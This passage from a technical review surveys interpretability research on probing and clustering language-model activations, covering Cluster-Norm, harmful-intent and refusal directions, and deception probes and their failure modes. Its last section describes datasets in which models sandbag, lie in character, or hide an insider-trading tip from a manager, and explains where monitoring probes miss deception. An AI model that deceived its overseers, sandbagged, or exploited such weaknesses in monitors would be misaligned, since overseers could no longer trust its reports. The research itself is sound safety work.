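"Banana" appears in both versions of a pair, so one might expect it to disappear when the method takes the difference. Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, offer an explanation. A model may represent a combination of two features in a direction of its own, for instance an answer of "positive" followed by "Banana". The answer word then has a slightly different effect in the two halves of the dataset. In simplified form:

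difference in a banana pair = *a* + *b* ± *t*

difference in a shed pair = *a* − *b* ± *t*

Here *a* is the usual effect of the answer word, *b* is the change that the added word makes to that effect, and *t* is the effect of truth, whose sign depends on which answer is correct. Half the pairs contain each word, so the average difference over the dataset is *a*. Subtracting *a* leaves *b* ± *t* for the banana pairs and −*b* ± *t* for the shed pairs. If *b* is larger than *t*, k-means splits the pairs by the added word.

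The same paper explains why CCS has this weakness even though its formula never mentions variance. Let *X* and *Y* be the positions of the two halves of a pair along some direction. After the averages have been subtracted,

variance of (*X* − *Y*) = average of *X*² + average of *Y*² − 2 × average of *XY*

The right-hand side is large when the positions are far from zero, which makes the probe confident, and have opposite signs, which makes it consistent. A direction with high variance within the pairs therefore tends to get a low loss. This fits another result from Farquhar and colleagues, that CCS and PCA agreed more often than two independent methods with the same accuracy would.

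### Removing the prominent feature first

Laurito and colleagues tried to remove *b* without knowing what it is. Their method, Cluster-Norm, averages the two activations in each pair and clusters these averages with HDBSCAN, an algorithm that finds dense regions. The banana and shed pairs should end up in different clusters. Within each cluster, the method then subtracts the average "Yes" activation from the "Yes" activations, does the same for "No", and divides each set by its standard deviation. In a banana cluster the average difference between the "Yes" and "No" activations is *a* + *b*, so only ±*t* remains.

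The table gives their results for Mistral-7B at layer 24 of 32. The supervised probe shows how much was recoverable.

| Distraction | Method | Accuracy with ordinary normalisation | Accuracy with Cluster-Norm | Accuracy of supervised probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | CCS | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.94 |
| Random words | PCA | 0.51 | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| Alice's opinion | CCS | 0.56 | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| Alice's opinion | PCA | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.85 |

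When prompts contained random words, the sentiment of a review was almost fully recoverable from a layer where PCA did no better than chance. Laurito and colleagues used separate training and test data, so this is better evidence than the T5 result. They also tested six models at a quarter, half and three quarters of their depth and at the final layer. On the prompts with random words, Cluster-Norm did better than ordinary normalisation across these depths. In preliminary tests, probes were most accurate between 50 and 90 percent of the way through the model. Where a concept is easiest to read is therefore partly a separate question from whether something else hides it.

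They found that the distractions had less effect than in Farquhar and colleagues' experiments. In Mistral-7B, only a few CCS probes learned Alice's opinion, although most still failed to classify the reviews. They also could not reproduce one of the earlier results in any of the three models they tried. In that experiment, Alice deliberately gives wrong answers about companies. Nearly half the original CCS probes had matched her answers on those questions, while k-means and PCA mostly gave the correct topic.

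Another experiment in the same paper, with no added distraction, shows most clearly that a concept can be recoverable without being dominant. Mistral-7B judged whether answers to questions were true after one of three introductions. PCA's accuracy was 0.66 with a plain prompt and 0.79 with an instruction to interpret the questions literally and avoid common myths. It was also 0.79 when the same instruction was attributed to a Professor Smith. The supervised probe scored 0.81 with all three. The prompt changed how much truth contributed to the variance but not how accurately the probe could detect it. Cluster-Norm made almost no difference here, since there was no separate feature to remove.

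Cluster-Norm also assumes that the average of a pair contains no information about the correct answer. Both versions contain the same review, though, so their average may well reflect whether the review is favourable. If the clusters separated favourable reviews from unfavourable ones, "positive" would be correct for every pair in one cluster and wrong for every pair in the other. Subtracting the cluster averages would then remove the signal the method is meant to protect.

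### Later tests on facts, politics and malicious commands

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, repeated the test with a newer model, Llama 3.1 8B, and more natural distractions. The model compared a correct and an incorrect solution to a school maths problem. When the prompt attributed one of the two answers, chosen at random, to a professor, the accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation in one of the solutions changed accuracy by less than 5 points for most methods, and a change of tense by less than 2. Distractions evidently differ a lot in prominence, and their order would be hard to predict without running the experiment.

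They also used public statements with two labels each, one for factual correctness and one for political leaning. When the prompt asked whether a statement was factually correct, the results of every method except a group that combined many PCA directions matched the political labels better than the correctness labels. With online comments, most methods detected toxicity about as well as sexual explicitness, or better, even when the prompt asked only about sexual explicitness. Some of the affected methods use the probabilities of the model's answers instead of activations, so the problem extends beyond clustering.

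Cluster-Norm gave no appreciable improvement on the maths problems with the professor's answer, so the correction is unreliable. This doesn't refute the earlier results, because the model, the task and the wording all differed.

The most safety-relevant test used sequences of ten computer commands, some of which downloaded and ran malicious software. When 99 or 100 percent of the training examples were safe, no method that learned from those examples reached an AUROC above 0.75. Performance was already low when half the examples were malicious. *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), a summary of the same work, attributes this partly to prominent features such as answer length. A probe trained with labels on a much easier task, comparing the sizes of numbers, reached 0.87 in the 70-billion-parameter Llama but only 0.67 in the smaller one.

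In another dataset, Canavan and colleagues mixed maths solutions with political opinions. CCS learned to distinguish maths from politics. Clustering might similarly split harmful and harmless prompts by their source dataset.

### Harmful statements at different layers

*Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* (Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal, 2026) tested whether CCS probes could separate harmful statements from safe ones at every layer of 16 models. The statements came in pairs, one harmful and one safe. Some pairs expressed opposite views of the same group, such as that women are too emotional to lead and that women are effective leaders. Others differed only by the word "not". The researchers added "Yes" and "No" to each statement and trained a probe at each layer.

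In models with at least 2 billion parameters, an unsupervised probe reached 62.5 percent accuracy at 52 percent of the layers and 75 percent accuracy at 28 percent of the layers. In smaller models, it reached those accuracies at 19 and 1.6 percent of the layers. So even with contrast pairs built around the concept, the probe separated it well at only a minority of layers.

Accuracy alone can hide contradictions, so they also measured how far a probe accepts both members of a pair:

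contradiction = *p*(safe, yes) × *p*(harmful, yes) + *p*(safe, no) × *p*(harmful, no)

If the probe gives 0.92 to the safe statement with "Yes" and 0.14 to the harmful one, and the complementary values with "No", the index is 0.20. If it gives 0.85 and 0.88, the index is 0.77. An uninformative probe that returns 0.5 for every input has an index of 0.5. In the larger models, the median index across layers with at least 75 percent accuracy was 0.41, which is not much better.

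Some evidence suggests that the probes respond to meaning. When Sadiekh and colleagues replaced "not" with the meaningless string "ttt", the consistency scores of the larger models got clearly worse. The presence of "not" can't explain the accuracy, because the word appears in 53 percent of the harmful statements and 48 percent of the safe ones. However, the study didn't include a competing feature like Alice's opinion. It therefore shows that harmfulness can be prominent in carefully matched pairs, but not that it would remain prominent in ordinary text.

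### Large coordinates and a shared direction

Distances between activations depend partly on properties that have little to do with concepts. In many transformers, a few of the thousands of coordinates take far larger values than the rest. Activations at one layer may also share a large common component, which is why the activations of random words in GPT-2 looked so similar.

A large coordinate that is the same for every text distorts cosine similarities but has no effect on k-means or Ward's method, which use straight-line distances. For example, the activations (100, 1) and (100, −1) have a cosine similarity of 0.9998, which makes them almost identical by that measure. Subtracting their average gives (0, 1) and (0, −1), whose cosine similarity is −1. The straight-line distance between the two activations is 2 both before and after the subtraction.

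A large coordinate that varies between texts affects the clusters. Suppose the first coordinate is 100 for half the texts and 50 for the others, while the second is 1 or −1. K-means splits the texts by the first coordinate, whatever it represents. If the researcher first divides each vector from the same layer by its length, the first coordinate becomes almost exactly 1 for every text and the second becomes ±0.01 or ±0.02, so k-means splits by the second.

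These distortions also change with depth, as the average similarity of random activations does in Llama's early layers. So if the clusters change between neighbouring layers, a researcher should check whether the size of a few coordinates also changed before concluding that the model has started to represent a new concept.

### What each correction assumes

Several of the methods above change the distances before clustering. Most of these corrections require researchers to know something about the data or the concept.

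| Correction | Effect on the distances | What the researcher must know or assume |
|---|---|---|
| Subtract the overall average | changes cosine similarities but not straight-line distances | nothing about the texts |
| Subtract the average of each known group | removes the difference between, say, languages or topics | which property to remove, and that it is unrelated to the concept |
| Divide each coordinate by its standard deviation | shrinks large coordinates and enlarges small ones | that all coordinates deserve equal weight |
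| Build contrast pairs | cancels most of what both versions share | a question about the concept with two opposite answers |
| Train an SAE | replaces one overall distance with many separate features | how large the dictionary should be, and which features to examine |

Subtracting each topic's average would solve the problem in the two-property example, because deception would then be the largest remaining difference. But if 90 percent of the legal texts and 10 percent of the medical ones were deceptive, the topic averages would contain much of the difference between deceptive and honest texts, and subtracting them would reduce the variance due to deception from 1 to 0.36.

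Dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation helps only partly. At the earlier layer of the example, it reduces the advantage of topic over deception from a factor of 25 to about 2, so k-means still splits by topic. It also enlarges the coordinates that contain only noise. Splitting the activations in half along the deception coordinate would now remove 0.68 of variance, compared with 0.64 along a coordinate with no groups, and an activation may have thousands of those. Canavan and colleagues tried something similar by combining many random probes, scaled to have equal variance, but this lowered accuracy on the maths problems with a professor's answer.

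Contrast pairs are more powerful, probably because they bring in the most knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues cite an analysis by Emmons (2023), which found that PCA on the pairs was about 97 to 98 percent as effective as CCS in the original experiments. Most of the success therefore came from the pairs, and little from the formula meant to identify truth. Researchers have to know which question to ask before they can build the pairs, so the pairs are of limited use for finding a concept nobody has thought of. The pairs also don't determine whose answer the method finds. Burns, who helped develop CCS, argued in 2022 that a model would contain only a few truth-like features, so researchers could list them and pick out the model's own belief. Farquhar and colleagues disagree, arguing that representing the beliefs of many political groups, cultures and famous people helps a model predict text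 from the internet, and that each set of beliefs would be just as consistent as the model's own.

An SAE lets researchers examine a small feature separately, even if a larger one dominates the distances. But its training rewards low squared error. In the example, leaving out the topic direction adds 25 to the SAE's error per text, while leaving out deception adds 1, or 0.04 if only 1 percent of the texts are deceptive. A limited dictionary may therefore have no feature for deception. If it has one, somebody still has to recognise it among thousands of others, usually with labelled examples. Clustering the texts by which features are active would give small and large features the same weight, but a single deception feature would then be outnumbered by the many that mainly reconstruct common words.

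## Harmful intent: at which layers it can be read and where it forms groups

A request has harmful intent if the user wants help with something that would hurt someone. Harmful intent often occurs with harmful vocabulary in the request's surface form, such as "kill" or "bomb", and with refusal in the model's output. Any of the three could produce a cluster that a researcher would label "harmful".

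The four requests below separate harmful intent from alarming wording. The first is about stopping a computer program. The last column describes a hypothetical model that reacts mainly to alarming words.

| Request | Harmful words | Harmful intent | Model's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| How do I kill a Python process? | yes | no | refuses |
| How do I kill my neighbour's dog? | yes | yes | refuses |
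| How can I read my partner's messages without her noticing? | no | yes | answers |
| How do I bake bread? | no | no | answers |

Clustering by vocabulary would group the first two requests, while clustering by intent would group the second and third. Clustering by this model's response gives the same groups as vocabulary. A model that judged every request correctly would refuse the second and third, so its refusals would match intent. Researchers therefore need requests that the model misjudges if they want to tell intent from refusal.

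Clusters based on alarming words, harmful intent and refusal might appear at different depths. Related words are already close together at the embedding layer, so a cluster of alarming words could form in the first few layers. Intent depends on how words combine, such as "kill" with "process", and the model needs attention to combine them. Refusal should become visible once the model starts computing its reply, and answers to multiple-choice questions formed clusters from just past the middle layer. Clusters labelled "harmful" at layers 3 and 25 might therefore have little else in common.

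### High scores at almost every layer

Probes can separate harmful from harmless requests at nearly any depth. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (Llorente-Saguer, 2026) tested every layer of 12 small models from four families, with 0.5 to 1.3 billion parameters. The simplest probe subtracts the average activation of 100 harmless prompts from that of 100 harmful ones and scores a new prompt by how far its activation lies along the resulting direction. The harmful prompts came from AdvBench and the harmless ones from Alpaca, a general instruction dataset.

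This probe reached an average AUROC of 0.975 at the layer that did best on a separate set of prompts. Optimising the direction raised the average to 0.982. In three of the four families, the AUROC was above 0.92 from the early layers onward, so the best layer was only slightly better than many others. The position of the best layer varied widely.

| Family | Number of layers | Best layer | Relative depth |
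|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2 | 16 | 5 or 6 | 0.31 to 0.38 |
| Qwen3.5 | 24 | 10 or 22 | 0.42 or 0.92 |
| Gemma-3 | 26 | 19 | 0.73 |
| Qwen2.5 | 24 | 22 | 0.92 |

Llorente-Saguer chose these layers using only 50 harmful and 50 harmless prompts. With scores this high, a few prompts could determine which layer ranks first, so the table is weak evidence about where a model represents intent.

Qwen2.5 was the exception to the flat pattern. With the simpler probe, its AUROC fell below 0.80 in layers 2 to 20, but a second kind of probe, which uses the angle between an activation and a learned direction, stayed above 0.95 throughout. The information was therefore still present in those layers. One possible cause of the drop is a few very large coordinates, which have less influence on the angle because it ignores a vector's length.

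Goel and colleagues found an AUROC of about 0.9 in both early and final layers of larger models (3 to 8 billion parameters), which fits the flat pattern. But their probe predicted whether a prompt would draw a harmful response, so its target mixes the user's intent with the model's behaviour. The most informative layers also differed between model families and sizes, so they combined the scores from several layers.

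Harmful intent can be readable before the response is settled. *SafeDepth* (Li and Harris, 2026) reports that it can already be read from a Llama model's intermediate layers, while later layers still affect whether the response is safe.

### How much wording alone can explain

A high score in an early layer is less surprising if it reflects wording rather than intent. In the version of AdvBench that Llorente-Saguer used, every prompt ended in a full stop, compared with 0.1 percent of the Alpaca prompts. A classifier using only the final punctuation mark had an AUROC above 0.99. Llorente-Saguer removed the punctuation before collecting any activations. Otherwise, clustering the last tokens at the embedding layer could have separated the two collections almost perfectly, and a researcher might have concluded that harmful intent is represented before the model's first layer.

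In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained a simple classifier to distinguish harmful from harmless collections by counting words and short word sequences, without using a language model. Its accuracy ranged from 84 to 100 percent and was usually above 95. Probes on the last layer of Gemma, Llama and Qwen models scored above 98 percent on the same task, so little of their accuracy needs to be explained by an understanding of intent.

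They then had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of each prompt with harmless content while keeping its grammar and length. For example, "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes still classified 63 to 92 percent of these harmless prompts as harmful. When GPT-4o rephrased the same harmless content in a different style, the probes classified 83 to 100 percent of the prompts correctly. The probes had evidently learned the phrasing typical of the harmful collections. This happened at the last layer, so using a late layer does not prevent the problem.

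The probes also failed on new collections. One probe for Llama-3.1-8B learned to separate ForbiddenQuestions, a set of harmful questions, from Alpaca with 99.4 percent accuracy, but then classified only 15 percent of AdvBench as harmful. The probe may have learned to separate questions from instructions, in which case it would classify AdvBench as harmless because AdvBench, like Alpaca, consists of instructions.

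Researchers often control for vocabulary with XSTest, whose safe part contains 250 harmless prompts with alarming words, including questions about killing a Python process. Wang and colleagues' probes classified 40 to 80 percent of these prompts as harmful, while Llorente-Saguer's results look much better.

| Harmful collection | AUROC against Alpaca | AUROC against XSTest |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 0.992 | 0.998 |
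| HarmBench | 0.961 | 0.979 |
| JailbreakBench | 0.962 | 0.975 |

If these probes relied on alarming words, XSTest should have been harder to separate from the harmful prompts than Alpaca was. It was slightly easier, so vocabulary is unlikely to be the main explanation. The result also suggests that something else sets XSTest apart, possibly sentence form again, since many of its prompts are questions and the AdvBench prompts are instructions. Part of the disagreement with Wang and colleagues may also come from the measure, because AUROC only measures how well the probes rank harmful prompts above harmless ones. At a threshold that flagged 1 percent of the harmless prompts, Llorente-Saguer's optimised probes detected about 80 percent of the harmful ones.

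XSTest also contains unsafe questions written as contrasts to the safe ones. Training and testing a probe on both sets at every layer would hold sentence form and much of the vocabulary constant. The first layer at which the probe succeeded would be better evidence of where the model computes intent.

Words unrelated to harm can also trigger a probe. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in LLMs through Subconcept Probing* (2025) reports that the highest-scoring tokens included "say", "top" and "stopped".

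### Features at four layers

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) seem to give a more detailed picture of how the representation of harm changes. In *Multilingual Safety Signals Are Multi-Layered*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) examined SAE features that respond to harmful HarmBench prompts in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers. They summarised what the features at each of four layers had in common.

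| Layer | Summary | Examples of features |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | words and local meaning | spoofing, lying, spying |
| 7 | concrete harmful scenarios | hoaxes, crimes, making bombs or guns |
| 11 | harmful intent and deception | fraud, illicit requests, hiding evidence |
| 15 | broad violations of safety policy | illegal activities, abuse and hate, conspiracy theories |

The order fits the idea that models process words first and intent later. But the summaries are the researchers' interpretation of a few representative features, and the examples support them only loosely. "Lying" and "spying" at layer 3 are not obviously more about words than "fraud" at layer 11. A reader would struggle to sort the four lists by layer if they were shuffled.

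A feature's name also doesn't establish what activates it. A feature called "fraud" might respond to the word itself, and would then be active when somebody asks how to report fraud. It would be better evidence of intent if it stayed inactive for that question but responded to a fraudulent request that never uses the word. Even then, it would show that the layer contains the concept, not that requests cluster by it. "Deception" in the table refers to the subject of the user's request, not to deception by the model.

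In a separate analysis of the same model, Li and colleagues measured how much each layer influences whether the model responds safely to harmful prompts in 18 languages. Layer 8 mattered in many of them, but influence also peaked at layers 12 to 14 for Japanese and Korean and at layers 18, 19 and 29 for Dutch. The analysis concerns the model's response rather than its recognition of intent, but it suggests that a layer chosen with English prompts may not be the best one for other languages.

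### The same layer at different tokens

Chat software puts a user's request in a template, with markers before and after the request, and the model starts its reply after the last marker. A researcher can collect a vector at the last token of the request, at the last token of the template, or from all the tokens together.

Llorente-Saguer's layer-by-layer results used max pooling, which takes the highest value of each coordinate across all tokens. If a prompt has two tokens with activations (3, 0) and (1, 5), max pooling gives (3, 5), while the last token alone gives (1, 5). A single alarming word can therefore set a coordinate for the whole prompt. This may help explain the high scores in early layers, where attention has had few layers in which to carry information to the last token.

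In four instruction-tuned models, Llorente-Saguer compared the harm direction from max pooling with the one from the last token of the template, using the same layer and prompts. The two were 73 degrees apart on average, where 90 would mean they had nothing in common. In the main experiment, the simple and optimised probes gave directions only 9 degrees apart, so the choice of tokens affected the direction far more than the choice of fitting method.

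Both directions worked well as probes, with an average AUROC of 0.99 on their own kind of vector and at least 0.91 on the other kind. But they were not interchangeable. When Llorente-Saguer removed the last-token direction from all the activations and fitted new probes, the AUROC of the max-pooled probes changed by at most 0.02, while that of the last-token probes fell by 0.19 to 0.40. A description such as "the harm direction at layer 11" therefore also needs to specify the tokens. Similarly, two researchers who cluster the same prompts at the same layer could find different groups if they use different tokens.

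### Requests that the model gets wrong

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, used the model's mistakes to separate intent from refusal. At each layer of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, they computed two centres. One was the average activation of harmful requests that the model refused, and the other was the average of harmless requests that it answered. They scored every other request by

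*s* = similarity to the refused harmful centre − similarity to the answered harmless centre

using cosine similarity. For requests that the model handles correctly, a positive score could reflect either harmfulness or refusal. So they looked at harmful requests that the model answered and harmless ones that it refused.

| Request | Nearer centre at the last token of the request | Nearer centre at the last token of the template |
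|---|---|---|
| Harmful, but the model answered | harmful | harmless |
| Harmless, but the model refused | harmless | harmful |

The activations grouped by whether the request was harmful at the end of the request, and by whether the model refused at the end of the template. The grouping by harmfulness held on average across all the layers of all three models. The grouping by refusal appeared in early layers of Llama 3 and Qwen2 but only in later layers of Llama 2. When Zhao and colleagues examined the tokens around these two positions, averaging over layers 9 to 20, only the last token of the request showed the grouping by harmfulness in every model.

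This is the most direct evidence that a "harmful" group can mean two things within one layer. But the finding that the harmfulness pattern holds across all layers is a reason for caution. Very little context has reached the last token after one or two layers, so it would be surprising to find prompts grouped by intent rather than wording that early.

The choice of prompts makes wording a plausible cause. The refused harmless requests came from XSTest, and the rest of XSTest helped define the harmless centre. The harmful requests in both groups came from AdvBench, JailbreakBench and Sorry-Bench, a similar collection. Each test group therefore shared sources, or at least a style, with the centre it was near. If XSTest questions end in a question mark and harmful instructions don't, the last token of the request would also differ systematically.

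Wording could also explain why the refusal pattern appears so early. XSTest includes words like "strangle" because they lead models to refuse by mistake, and models may be more likely to answer harmful requests that are worded mildly. The refused and answered requests would then differ in vocabulary, as they do for the imaginary model in the opening table. The groups might therefore reflect alarming words in early layers, and reflect the decision to refuse only in later layers.

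A further experiment supports the distinction between harmfulness and refusal. Zhao and colleagues took the difference between the harmful and harmless centres at the end of the request and added this harmfulness direction to the activations of harmless requests. When they then asked the model whether the request could cause harm, its answer began to change from "No" to "Certainly", meaning yes. Adding the corresponding refusal direction generally left the answer at "No". Shared wording can't easily explain this result, because a direction that represented only question marks and sentence form should not change the model's judgment of harm.

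Adding the harmfulness direction also made models refuse harmless requests. Refusals were most frequent at layer 9 of 32 in the two Llama models and around layer 13 of 28 in Qwen2, or between about a quarter and half of the way through the network. The effect was much weaker in Llama 2 and Qwen2 than in Llama 3.

### Whether harmful requests would form one cluster

Zhao and colleagues call their groups clusters, but they used labels to define the two centres, so their method is closer to a probe than to k-means. If the harmful and harmless requests cover the same topics, topic hardly affects which centre is nearer. A harmful legal request can therefore go to the correct group even if it lies much closer to harmless legal requests than to harmful medical ones. K-means would sort such requests by topic, as it did with the honest and deceptive texts in the previous section.

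There is also reason to doubt that harmful requests form a single group. Zhao and colleagues computed separate directions for different kinds of harm. In Qwen2, the harmfulness direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average cosine similarity of 0.6 with those for other categories. For the refusal directions, the average was 0.89. If all the directions start from the same harmless centre and have the same length *d*, the distance between the centres of two harmful categories is

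distance = *d* × √(2 − 2 × similarity)

This gives 0.89*d* for harmfulness and 0.47*d* for refusal. At the end of the request, hateful requests would be almost as far from other harmful requests as from harmless ones. A clustering algorithm might therefore split harmful requests into several groups by kind of harm, and someone looking for a single "harmful" cluster would miss them. At the end of the template, the categories lie closer together and are more likely to form a single group, but that group represents refusal.

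Tests on new data are consistent with this. Zhao and colleagues turned the harmfulness score, averaged over all layers, into a detector. On a collection of harmful texts from OpenAI, the detector for Qwen2 recognised only 22 percent of the sexual content. After they added a few harmful examples from that category to those that define the harmful centre, it recognised 94 percent. Detection also improved in the other categories, which suggests that the original examples covered only part of the region where harmful requests lie.

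Llorente-Saguer's study gives a rough idea of how prominent harm is. The direction along which harmless prompts varied most was nearly at right angles to the harm direction, and separated harmful from harmless prompts with an average AUROC of 0.66. Because it was computed from harmless prompts alone, it doesn't determine how a mixture of both would cluster. A random direction did almost as well, averaging 0.64 after correcting the sign where necessary. Random directions rarely line up with any particular difference, so this suggests that the gap between the two kinds of prompt was fairly large compared with the overall spread. Harmful and harmless prompts might therefore form separate clusters at these layers, though the cause could be a difference in style between the two collections.

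In *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics*, Mohammad and Bayazıt (2026) measured how prominent harm is at each layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They found a harm direction for each layer and computed its cosine similarity with the last token's activation. For harmful prompts, the similarity was near zero up to about layer 8, then rose steadily to at least about 0.4. For harmless prompts, it stayed near zero on average. At a similarity of 0.4, the harm direction accounts for 16 percent (0.4 squared) of the activation's squared length. If this pattern holds generally, harm accounts for very little of the activation in early layers, even where a probe can read it, and is more able to shape clusters in later layers.

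The paper credits several well-known results to the wrong authors, so its numbers deserve less weight. It also contains evidence that wording affects detection. A linear classifier on the embedding layer, before any attention, reached average F1 scores of 79 to 85 out of 100 on eight collections of prompts, compared with 85 to 89 for a detector that used every layer. Requests designed to disguise their purpose crossed the detection threshold at about layer 7, while social stereotypes did so at about layer 19. Disguised intent would presumably take more layers to recognise, so the early detection may reflect the prompts' unusual style.

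The later rise in similarity is also ambiguous. If the prompts included a chat template, their last token is where Zhao and colleagues found that prompts group by whether the model refuses them. The rise could then come from the model preparing to refuse rather than from a clearer representation of what the user wants.

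## Deception and awareness of being tested: why the best layer moves

The text of a harmful request usually shows a careful reader what the user wants. Deception is harder to find because it depends on how a model's words relate to what the model represents as true. For example, "I do not know the answer" is a lie only if the model internally represents the answer.

In real data, the same words can be a lie in one reply and an honest answer in another. Liars' Bench (Kretschmar and colleagues, 2025) collects lies and honest answers from four language models. In one part, the models say whether they know the answer to a hazardous question. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) found 190 identical replies from Llama-3.3-70B, of which 78 were lies and 112 were honest. Clustering by wording would put all 190 in one group. To tell them apart, researchers first have to establish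 what the model believes. The benchmark takes this to be what the model consistently asserts when nothing pressures it to lie.

### What each dataset means by deception

Researchers use "deception" for several different things. A text, such as a crime novel, can be about deception without deceiving anybody. A statement can be false because the model is mistaken. A model can lie because the prompt tells it to. *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) defines strategic deception as a model trying to give its users false beliefs to pursue a goal. A model can do this without being told to lie.

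The table lists the main datasets. The first five come from the work of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, the rest from Liars' Bench.

| Dataset | What the model does in the deceptive cases | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Instructed-Pairs | states a true fact | the prompt tells it to pretend to be dishonest |
| Roleplaying | lies in character | the character has a reason to lie |
| Sandbagging | answers questions on dangerous science wrongly | instruction |
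| Insider Trading Report | leaves an illegal tip out of a report to its manager | pressure to make profits |
| Insider Trading Confirmation | denies the tip when the manager asks | it has already hidden the tip |
| Convincing Game | persuades the user of something false about itself | instruction |
| Harm-pressure choice | picks an answer that it doesn't believe | a harmful scenario |
| Harm-pressure knowledge report | denies knowing an answer that it knows | a hazardous question |
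| Gender Secret | denies knowing the user's gender | training |

None of these datasets consists of texts about deception or honest mistakes, but they still differ a good deal. Only the insider-trading sets come close to the strategic deception that most worries safety researchers.

Instructed-Pairs is a common training set for deception probes, although it contains no lies. The model's statement is the same true fact in both halves of a pair, and only the instruction before it differs, so a probe learns what the instruction changes. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) found that in a similar dataset, 29 to 41 percent of the supposedly deceptive answers may not have been lies, because the model had answered correctly despite the instruction. The probes detected these answers as reliably as the actual lies, with an AUROC of at least 0.998 for both. They may have detected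 an intention to deceive, or just the presence of a prompt that asks for deception.

### A probe that works at layer 22 and not at layer 24

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained a linear probe on Instructed-Pairs, using activations after layer 22 of 80 in Llama-3.3-70B (a relative depth of 0.28). They averaged the probe's scores over the tokens of each response. The AUROC was 0.964 on Roleplaying, 0.974 on Insider Trading Confirmation, 0.983 on Sandbagging and 0.999 on Insider Trading Report.

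A monitor also needs a threshold that limits false alarms, because most of the responses it reads are harmless. With its threshold set to flag 1 percent of ordinary chat responses, the monitor caught 95 to 99 percent of the deceptive ones. A probe two layers later caught almost none of the deception in either insider-trading dataset, even though it still separated deceptive from honest responses fairly well.

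A made-up example shows how both can be true.

| Average score | Layer 22 | Layer 24 |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive insider-trading replies | 6 | 3 |
| Honest insider-trading replies | 4 | 1 |
| Threshold from ordinary chat | 5 | 5 |

The gap between deceptive and honest replies is 2 at both layers, so the AUROC can stay the same. But at layer 24 the deceptive replies fall below the threshold. This can happen if the probe's scores for this kind of scenario shift relative to its scores for ordinary chat, even if the model represents deception the same way at both layers.

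The real probe also scored honest replies in these scenarios higher than ordinary chat, often above the threshold. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues think it responds partly to whether a situation has anything to do with deception. A cluster at this layer might likewise contain every reply about insider trading, honest or not.

Even at the same layer, a probe's results at a strict threshold vary more than its AUROC. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) rebuilt the layer-22 probe and got an AUROC of 0.963 on Roleplaying, almost exactly the original figure. But at the 1 percent threshold, the rebuilt probe caught 87 percent of the deceptive replies, compared with 96 percent for the original.

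### The best depth depends on the lie

Boxo and colleagues (2025) found that deception probes do little better than chance in early layers, peak in the middle to late ones and then decline slightly. Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, therefore expected probes to do better at 66 percent of the model's depth than at 20 percent. They tested this on Mistral-Small-3.1 (24 billion parameters) with two kinds of probe. They trained the first on other examples of deception. They trained the second on half of the dataset under test, and its input was the model's activation after the question "Was your last response deceptive?" and the answer "No".

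| Dataset | Trained on other lies, 20% depth | Trained on other lies, 66% depth | Trained on the same lies, 20% depth | Trained on the same lies, 66% depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convincing Game | 0.76 | 0.84 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gender Secret | 0.40 | 0.56 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Harm-pressure choice | 0.64 | 0.31 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| Harm-pressure knowledge report | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.94 | 0.95 |

The numbers are AUROCs, so a value below 0.5 means that the probe tended to rank honest replies above lies. On harm-pressure choice, a probe trained on other lies does much worse at the deeper layer, while one trained on the same lies does slightly better. The deeper layer evidently still contains the information, but the direction learned from other lies points the wrong way there. The best layer for detecting deception therefore depends on the training examples as well as on the model.

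Wording may explain why probes at two layers ranked the knowledge reports in opposite ways. The standard Liars' Bench probe for Llama-3.3-70B, at layer 20 of 80, had an AUROC of 0.12 on these reports. Al Zami and colleagues trained a probe in the same way at the middle layer, and it ranked the same replies well, although it flagged none of the lies at the 1 percent threshold. The better ranking is weak evidence for choosing the middle layer, because 125 of the 139 lies in this dataset are denials of knowledge. A rule that only checks whether a reply denies knowing the answer has an AUROC of 0.916 without using any activations. Both probes might have responded to the wording of a denial, but with opposite signs.

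Different kinds of lie seem to need different directions even within one layer. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) worked mainly at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. When they trained a separate probe for each of ten datasets, the AUROC was at least 0.993 on nine of them, but a single general probe, trained like Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probe, averaged 0.689.

Kumar tested whether a better layer would solve this. In Gemma 3 models, probes trained on one of three kinds of deception often failed on the other two. In the 27-billion-parameter model, a probe trained on instructed lies had an AUROC of 0.15 on MASK, a set of answers that contradict the model's estimated beliefs. Kumar then retrained each probe at the layer that was best for the kind of deception it would be tested on. The average AUROC fell slightly, from 0.71 to 0.66 in the 12-billion-parameter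 model and from 0.60 to 0.57 in the larger one. The averages before retraining don't match Kumar's main results, which average 0.58 and 0.42, so the exact figures are not very reliable, but they give no sign that changing layers would help.

### How precisely anyone can locate the best layer

A simpler problem with many comparisons of layers is that several layers do almost equally well. Kumar trained probes to detect instructed lies at every layer of four Gemma 3 models and chose the best layer in two ways. One left out the first 30 percent of layers, where the instruction itself might be easy to detect. The other used all layers and repeated the choice on thousands of random resamples of the data.

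| Model | Number of layers | Best layer, without the first 30% | Median best layer over the resamples | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 26 | 8 | 13 | 7 to 25 |
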